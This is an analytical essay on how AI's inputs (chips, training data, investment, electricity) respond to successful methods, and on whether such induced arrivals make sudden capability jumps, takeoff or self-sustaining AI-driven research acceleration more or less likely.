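Little in the design of Google's chip was new in principle. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours so that the chip seldom has to fetch them from memory. Engineers had described such arrays by 1980, and had built chips for neural networks since about 1990. In 1995 researchers began installing 25 workstations with a custom chip for neural speech recognition, which ran networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation. The application and the speed-up were much the same as Google's, but no industry followed, most likely because the networks of 1995 did not yet work well enough to attract millions of users. Twenty years passed before a method made such a chip worth building at scale.

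Other companies invested in hardware for neural networks at about the same time. Microsoft put reprogrammable chips that could run neural networks into its data centres in 2015. After Google announced the TPU in May 2016, Intel bought two start-ups that made neural-network chips within four months, and venture capitalists put $1.5 billion into 45 such start-ups over 18 months. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, credit the TPU with inspiring all this. That is only partly convincing, because the founders of the companies Intel bought had responded to the success of neural networks before they could have heard of Google's chip.

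Chip designers also responded to the demand they could see, which was not always the largest. At a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016, nine papers, or 15% of the total, were about chips for neural networks. All nine looked at convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet contests, and only two mentioned any other kind. But convolutional networks made up only about 5% of the TPU's work at Google.

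### Rounder numbers and circuits for Transformers

Much scientific software needs 32-bit or 64-bit numbers to stay accurate. Neural networks need less precision. Dean explains that 16 bits are generally enough for training, and 8 or even 4 for running a finished network. Multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can use a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit numbers in the standard floating-point format, so a designer who knows that a chip is for neural networks can fit far more multipliers on it.

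Google's second TPU, deployed in 2017, could also train networks. It used a new 16-bit format that gives 8 bits to a number's range and 7 to its precision, where the standard format gives 5 and 10. Google chose this split because it had found that range mattered more than precision. The same year, Nvidia introduced circuits for multiplying matrices, called Tensor Cores, in its V100 chip. Its A100 chip, released in 2020, supported Google's format.

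In March 2022 NVIDIA announced the H100, which added an 8-bit floating-point format and a "transformer engine" that chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer of a network (NVIDIA, 2022). The 8-bit format alone doubles the number of operations per second compared with 16-bit. Only two of the chip's 66 processing clusters can still draw graphics. The new hardware gave researchers a reason to work out how to train large models with 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model this way in 2024 on a restricted version of the H100.

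These chips arrived long after the methods they served. The V100 came out five years after AlexNet, and the H100 was announced nearly five years after the first Transformer paper in June 2017. Transformers already made up 21% of Google's TPU work by early 2019, and 74% in 2026, so for years they ran on chips whose designers had not planned for them. The second TPU was well under way by May 2016, a year before the Transformer appeared, yet every training TPU through Ironwood (2025) has kept its basic layout.

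That could look like luck, and *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on its fourth-generation chip, acknowledges that it might have gone otherwise. Special circuits for recurrent networks would soon have been of little use, because those networks fell from 29% of the TPU's work in 2016 to almost none. The designers instead built a flexible chip, which suited language models that became popular only after it was deployed. But the match was not wholly an accident, because the Transformer's inventors had designed it to suit parallel chips.

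### Why better methods can raise spending on compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in an essay that methods needing less compute increase the demand for chips. Many people had predicted the opposite in early 2025, after DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

The prediction's opponents often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. The essay considers this a weak argument, because it holds for some resources and not others. More efficient use of water has often raised consumption, while more economical cars have mostly just saved fuel. What matters is the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy (a different quantity from the elasticity between chips and researchers). If p is the price of AI services relative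 to other goods and σ is this elasticity, then

$$\frac{\text{spending on AI}}{\text{spending on other goods}} \propto p^{\,1-\sigma}.$$

Suppose a better method cuts p to a third. If σ is 2, AI's share relative to other goods triples. If σ is 1, it stays the same, and if σ is 0.5, it falls to 58% of what it was. When compute is the main cost of AI, spending on compute changes in the same way. Epoch AI calls this the substitution effect, and expects it to be strong where AI can do work that people are now paid to do.

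Training has a rebound of its own, which the essay calls the performance effect. A better method makes a large training run yield a better model, so the large run becomes more attractive. Suppose that a run's value to a company grows as the power b of its effective compute, E × C, where E is the efficiency of the method and C the money spent. The most profitable budget then satisfies

$$C \propto E^{\,b/(1-b)}.$$

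A threefold gain in efficiency triples the budget if b = 0.5 and raises it by 44% if b = 0.25. If extra capability soon stops being worth anything, the budget falls. Some methods also do little to raise the budget. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, mostly lets more people reach a level of capability that others have already reached. DeepSeek's changes to the network itself should help the largest models too.

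The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. This refutes the claim that better methods must reduce spending, but it does not show how much of the rise better methods caused, because chips also became cheaper and investors more hopeful during the same period.

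A rebound also doesn't last forever. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then fell to about 0.6%, although computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes the fall to market saturation, as with mobile phones, where a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one. It expects AI to avoid saturation if AI can replace labour, which receives about 60% of national income. This depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and a reader who doubts the forecast should expect the rebound to weaken.

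### The investment boom of 2026

Capital spending by the largest builders of data centres has not weakened so far. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total for the four largest American builders at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. These companies also raised their full-year spending forecasts between January and October.

| Company | Forecast for 2026 in January | Forecast in October |
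|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives slightly different totals of $207 billion for the quarter and close to $750 billion for the year. These sums include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

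Google began the TPU to avoid doubling its data centres, but its quarterly capital spending has more than doubled in a single year, partly because of demand from customers. Its cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, and the company reports more demand for its data centres than it can meet. TPUs could reportedly bring in $75 billion of sales in 2027.

The money also depends on expectations that may change. Google, Amazon and Meta spent more cash in the quarter than their businesses generated, and Google and Meta plan to raise tens of billions from investors. When the four companies published these results, they lost about $900 billion in market value in one day.

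### What money cannot hurry

Companies can budget money for new chips faster than they can get the chips made. A new accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy, though Google once did it in 15 months with a simple design. Factories take longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in 2020, began building it in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024.

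Memory is a separate bottleneck, because large models need to move a lot of data on and off the chip. Each training TPU carried 16 gigabytes of fast memory in 2017 and 192 gigabytes in 2025. In December 2025 the American memory maker Micron told investors that it expected supplies to stay tight beyond 2026. Chip designers have to wait for memory makers to open new factories, however much money they have.

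Electricity may be the slowest input to expand. Google's largest TPU cluster of 2025 has 3,600 times the peak performance of its 2017 predecessor, counting 8-bit operations for the new cluster and 16-bit operations for the old one. That gain combines a 29-fold improvement in energy efficiency with a 123-fold increase in rated power. In the United States, a typical power project that opened in 2023 did so nearly five years after its developers first asked to connect it to the grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

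Shortages have already held up deployment. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. This would be an overhang like the one created by hardware without software, but with electricity as the missing complement. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

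Scarcity of power has redirected invention as Hicks would have predicted. Jouppi's team write that chip buyers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar. Between the TPU generations of 2021 and 2023, peak performance per watt rose by only 6%. From 2023 to 2025 it rose almost sixfold, although about half of that came from adding 8-bit arithmetic. Engineers have also shortened the wait for finished clusters. Google had to install and test all 1,024 chips in a TPU cluster of the 2018 generation before using any of them, but since the 2021 generation it has been able to use each rack of 64 as soon as it is ready.

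### Text that was already there

The largest dataset behind modern language models was started before they existed, for a different purpose. Gil Elbaz, a technology entrepreneur, founded the non-profit Common Crawl in 2007, ten years before the Transformer, to give researchers and small companies a copy of the web like the ones that search engines keep for themselves. In 2020 OpenAI drew about 60% of the training mix for its GPT-3 model from a filtered version of Common Crawl. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% had used Common Crawl data.

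Language researchers responded to the Transformer by cleaning existing text. In 2019, two years after the Transformer appeared, a Google team took one month's web crawl and removed non-English pages, lines that did not end in punctuation, and pages that contained computer code or placeholder text. The resulting dataset, C4, held about 750 gigabytes of English text. Researchers reused text gathered for another purpose because the Transformer had made it valuable, much as bicycle makers adopted a drill developed for gunmaking.

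Without Common Crawl, the large laboratories would probably have copied the web themselves. OpenAI had already built a smaller collection for an earlier model by following links from the discussion site Reddit. Small research groups would have lost more. The web's text would have been harder to replace than Common Crawl's copy of it. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour for $15, that much new text would take 11 billion hours and cost about $170 billion. No company would have paid this in 2017 to test an unproven method.

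### Data made to order

Other data exist only because a method needed them. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed, using simulated robots and video games, that a program could learn a task from people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked GPT-3's answers. The data covered only tens of thousands of prompts, but reviewers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

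As models improved, developers needed judgements that fewer people could give. In 2008 Sorokin and Forsyth paid five cents for each image label. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade problems for AI developers, said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. Reuters reported that Surge AI, another supplier, had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a competitor of Surge, though it also wanted to hire Scale's chief executive.

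Reinforcement learning created a market for environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act, each with a program that checks the result. An environment might contain a copy of a software project with a fault in it and tests that pass only after the model repairs the fault. A year after OpenAI announced o1, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Because this spending was only under discussion, the figure is better evidence of how quickly the market formed than of its size.

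High prices for human judgement have also encouraged people to do without it. In 2022 Anthropic trained a model partly on feedback from another model, which judged its answers using a list of written principles. DeepSeek's reasoning model learned largely from problems whose answers a program could check. The shortage of human judgement led to both data and data-saving methods, as one would expect from Acemoglu's model.

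### How much since 2012 was a response?

The dates make the responses easier to compare.

| What prompted the response | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek and Moonshot publish similar methods | 4 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Most ImageNet contestants use deep networks | 1 year |
| o1, September 2024 | Reports of large budgets for environments | 1 year |
| Forecast of voice-search demand, 2013 | Google's first TPU in use | about 2 years |
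| Transformer, June 2017 | C4, the cleaned web text | about 2 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Nvidia's first Tensor Cores | 5 years |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Nvidia announces the H100's transformer engine | nearly 5 years |

Methods spread within months because a team can copy one on the computers it already has. Purpose-made data take a year or two, and chips take two to five years. The energy patents that Popp studied followed prices at a pace within this range, but the comparison is loose because most of the table's entries are things people built and used, and that usually takes longer than filing a patent. The table also leaves out cases where no response followed, so the true lags are probably longer.

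Judging by their builders' motives and the order of events, most of the specialised hardware and nearly all the human feedback since 2012 were responses to successful methods. Investment now acts as a common cause by speeding up several inputs at once, but the investment boom is itself partly a response to the methods' success. Chance has therefore played a smaller part in AI's inputs arriving together since 2022 than it did in 2012.

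The new chips and datasets still relied on things that people had made for other reasons. Programmable GPUs came from gaming and scientific computing. The fast stacked memory in every training TPU first appeared in graphics cards in 2015. Programmers had spent decades writing tests for their own software, and a program can now use those tests to check a model's repairs. Cheap computing helped produce several of these, so their timing wasn't pure luck. The web is the clearest piece of luck, because billions of people had written down what they knew in machine-readable form before anyone had a method that could learn from all of it.

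Developers can buy more chips, expert answers and environments, but the stock of public human text doesn't grow to meet their demand. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the available stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued.

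## Do induced arrivals make sudden jumps in capability more or less likely?

Text had accumulated on the web for years before the Transformer could learn from it, which partly explains why language models then improved so quickly. An input often keeps growing while it waits for its complement, so the size of a jump depends on the length of the wait. When researchers respond quickly to one input by developing its complement, inputs come together often, but there is little time for unused input to accumulate. Inputs developed independently rarely come together quickly, and one can sit idle for decades. Whoever supplies the missing piece then benefits from all the accumulated growth at once.

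### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose that the idle input is hardware and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. In the earlier model of three inputs, the wait from the first arrival to the last averages 15 years if the lines are independent and 3 years if the first input induces the others. Over those waits the hardware gains

$$1.3^{15} \approx 51 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.3^{3} \approx 2.2.$$

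The second input to arrive may also improve while it waits for the last one. It waits ten years on average in the chance model and two in the induced one. If it also improves 1.3-fold a year, and capability depends on the product of the first two inputs, their combined gain when the last input arrives is about 706-fold (51 × 13.8) in the chance model and 3.7-fold (2.2 × 1.7) in the induced one.

| | Independent lines | Induced lines |
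|---|---|---|
| Gain of the first input over the average wait | 51-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Gain of two idle inputs together | 706-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Chance that the first input has gained at least tenfold | 66% | 2.5% |
| Capabilities completed in a century | 5.5 | 16 |
| Those that release at least a tenfold gain | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The last two rows assume that three new lines start as soon as the previous three have met. Induced lines then complete about three times as many capabilities, but only about a ninth as many come with a tenfold release. In this model, inducement makes progress faster and large jumps rarer.

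### What the example leaves out

While the other inputs are missing, an input improves only if people are working on it for another reason. Graphics chips improved because gamers paid for them, but an algorithm that nobody uses stays the same. Few inputs go completely unused, though, because developers without the best method still train larger models with the methods they have. They get part of the gain early, so the jump is smaller than the table suggests.

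Growth can also be much faster than 1.3-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, because companies are spending more and getting more for each dollar. At that rate the stock grows 36-fold in only three years, so a short response lag doesn't guarantee a small jump during an investment boom.

The induced model's most important omission is the time before anyone recognises that the missing input is worth having. It assumes that people start looking as soon as the first input appears. In the earlier single-complement example, the average wait was two years if people noticed the opportunity immediately, 4.7 years if noticing took five years on average, and ten years if they never noticed. Hardware improves 1.7-fold over two years, 3.4-fold over 4.7 years and 13.8-fold over ten.

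Late recognition can lead to a large jump even when the response is fast. If nobody sees the value of a missing method for 12 years and several teams then find it within three, hardware will have improved 51-fold, as much as in the chance model. Anyone who measured only the three years from recognition to invention would have expected a small jump. We can therefore learn little about unnoticed overhangs from lags measured from price changes or published results.

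### Does more hardware make the missing software easier to find?

Several AI researchers have argued, in different forms, that cheap processors will exceed the power of the human brain within several decades, that someone will probably write software for human-level AI within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. Its weakest premise is that software will follow hardware.

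Anders Sandberg summarised their evidence in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, but better software often produced bigger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that AI depends on rare insights that researchers have to reach one after another. Each experiment takes time to design and run, and the next can't begin until the results are in, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

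If hardware makes software easy to find, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They will have little left to run extra copies, and can make further progress only as fast as they get more chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips will keep improving long after they are good enough for human-level AI. The first system could then run in many copies or at high speed, and could help design its successors. Human-level AI would therefore bring gradual change if it came early and sudden change if it came late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently that it would arrive both late and smoothly.

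This is the trade-off between short and long response lags, applied to one very large capability. Its weakest assumption is that the software arrives all at once. If useful parts arrive years apart, each uses up some of the spare hardware, so even a late arrival could be smooth. The argument that an early arrival would be smooth also has a weakness, because modern networks need far more compute to train than to run. A company with barely enough chips to train a model can usually run a great many copies of it on those chips.

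Sandberg also noted that a late, sudden breakthrough is hard to prepare for. After decades of disappointment, few people would expect one or have much reason to maintain costly protections against it. He mentioned deliberately slowing chip improvement to keep the overhang small, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on neglected insights

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree mainly about whether AI's software will come in pieces. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concluded that people will build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and that those will already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over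 some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

His strongest argument is financial. Suppose a company can raise a large sum to train a system that would give it enormous power. Six months earlier, a rival could have raised half as much, trained a somewhat weaker system and made huge profits for six months. If investors can see that opportunity, somebody will already have taken it, so no developer will find a large gap to exploit. Competition therefore keeps response lags short wherever the missing input is visibly valuable.

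Christiano's "slow" takeoff could still be over quickly. In a September 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he described AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit within two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months). He claims that people would see the acceleration coming, not that they would have decades to adjust.

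Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain and have never built anything like a nuclear plant. A nuclear reactor is the clearest case, because its behaviour depends on the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. At 0.999, a neutron population shrinks to about 0.005% of its size over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. A reactor just below the threshold of 1 existed shortly before the first working one, but it produced almost nothing.

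He also pointed to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. Most of its ideas had precedents scattered across the field, but in his view only DeepMind knew how to combine them. This challenges the assumption that rivals will fill a gap, since the pieces were public and nobody else had combined them as effectively.

Christiano answered that such jumps happen where few people have been trying. DeepMind's Go programs broke the trend partly because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected similar jumps on any neglected problem, but not in leading AI systems once companies were spending heavily on them, because their engineers would already have made the easy improvements. He conceded that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100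 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. The four largest American builders of data centres expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, though that is capital spending and follows several years of large budgets.

Yudkowsky doubted that visible value always attracts investment. Designing a vaccine may take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so a tool that designs one in an hour earns little. A moderately powerful AI system might therefore change the economy too little to attract competitors or serve as a warning, while a much more powerful one could get around such obstacles.

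Each of them describes conditions that exist. Christiano's argument is strong for improvements that many companies want and can afford to look for, and the speed with which rivals copied AlexNet and OpenAI's o1 supports it, though those rivals were copying something that already worked. His argument is weaker for insights whose value nobody can see beforehand, and AI has had some of those. For example, nobody entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests. That gap probably lasted only a few years, and many more people, with far more money, are now looking for such gaps.

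### How often has progress jumped?

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress on the previous trend, and that five more clearly brought between ten and a hundred years. The project found 63 events behind its substantial jumps, so only about a quarter of them were clearly worth ten years or more.

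Large jumps therefore happen but are uncommon, and the study can't show how often they occur in general. The researchers mostly picked technologies that looked likely to have jumped, so the share of trends with a jump is probably much higher in their sample than among all technologies.

At least one of the jumps looks like an overhang being released. AI Impacts (2015) lists the speeds at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. In 1919 a bomber made the first non-stop flight at 106 knots, a gain equal to 351 years of earlier progress. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years, but until then none could carry enough fuel for the crossing. Engineers had developed this type of bomber for the First World War, not for ocean crossings. By contrast, the gain of about 500 years in 1957 came from an intercontinental missile, which engineers had designed to carry warheads that far.

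AlexNet does not count as a jump on this scale, since AI Impacts put it three to six years ahead of its trend and these lists start at ten years. Part of the reason is that a ten-year threshold requires a larger gain in faster-moving fields. Ten years of progress is nearly a 14-fold gain in hardware that improves 1.3-fold a year, but about a 10% gain in a field that improves 1% a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The index therefore shows progress speeding up and then holding steady, with no sudden jump. This is consistent with methods, data and hardware responding quickly to one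 another. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, reinforcement-learning methods, purpose-made training environments and spending on chips grew together. But an index built from many tests can hide jumps on individual ones, and this one covers only models that companies let others test.

The index also gives a rough size for the jumps in the worked example. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. A 51-fold release of hardware would then raise the score by about 26 points, slightly less than two years of progress at the current pace. The 706-fold release of two inputs would raise it by 43 points, or about three years of progress.

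Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* leads to similar figures by a different calculation. It estimates that effective compute, which counts better methods as extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 51-fold gain equals 1.7 years of growth. Releasing fifteen years of idle hardware would therefore not look like a century of progress today, because AI developers already increase their inputs so quickly. The same release would be a far larger break with the past in a field that had stalled because an input was missing.

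### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could shorten the response lag for methods by doing part of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. They multiply three quantities:

$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

Here r is the percentage by which methods eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. They estimate r at 1, because the efficiency of methods and the effort spent on them have both grown about threefold a year. The effect of better methods on the index is c, which they assume is 6.5, the same as for compute. One more index point raises research effort by a proportion u. The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

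Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the current figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported getting about four times as much done with AI, which is 9% a point when compounded over the 16 points. A self-sustaining acceleration would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect of each point to be rising.

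The conclusion is sensitive to r. They cite one estimate that methods improve tenfold a year across the whole process of developing a model. If research effort still grew threefold a year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. This doesn't show that the acceleration has begun, since the 9% is probably too high and research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, but the margin is too narrow to be reassuring.

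Crossing the threshold need not cause a sudden jump, because the speed of a takeoff depends on how far the feedback exceeds the threshold and how long each round takes. If the yearly improvement in methods is proportional to A^E, where A is their current efficiency and E is the strength of all the feedback, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1), so the threshold is E = 1. With E at 1.1, methods must become about 1,000 times more efficient before the growth rate doubles. With E at 1.5, a fourfold gain is enough. Yudkowsky's reactor takes off just above its threshold because neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, whereas generations of AI models have taken months.

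Automated research could shorten each round of improvement in methods much more than in chips, which depend on factories and electricity supplies that take years to build. If the new methods need larger training runs or more experiments, capability will rise only about as fast as companies can install more chips. If they work on the chips already installed, those chips are the overhang, and every data centre becomes more productive as soon as its owner updates the software.

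Forethought estimates that this overhang could be large enough for methods to become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI systems have taken over AI research. That would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The range comes from a simulation that draws its parameters from assumed distributions, so it reflects its designers' judgment of what is plausible more than measurements.

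Recent methods have tended to work best with a lot of compute, which would limit gains on a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues think induced innovation may explain this tendency. If it does, an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. A shortage of chips might then shift progress toward those methods without preventing the acceleration.

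AI systems are likely to speed up some parts of the work more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model consists of two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further gains in that process then save almost nothing until the other one improves. To outsiders, the spurt would look like a sudden jump followed by a return to the earlier pace.

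An experiment at METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found something similar. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress almost stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a small model, and newer systems may do better, but it suggests that agents are currently quicker at using up known kinds of improvement than at finding new ones.

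Better AI models can also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower, and it can run into obstacles that research doesn't remove. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.
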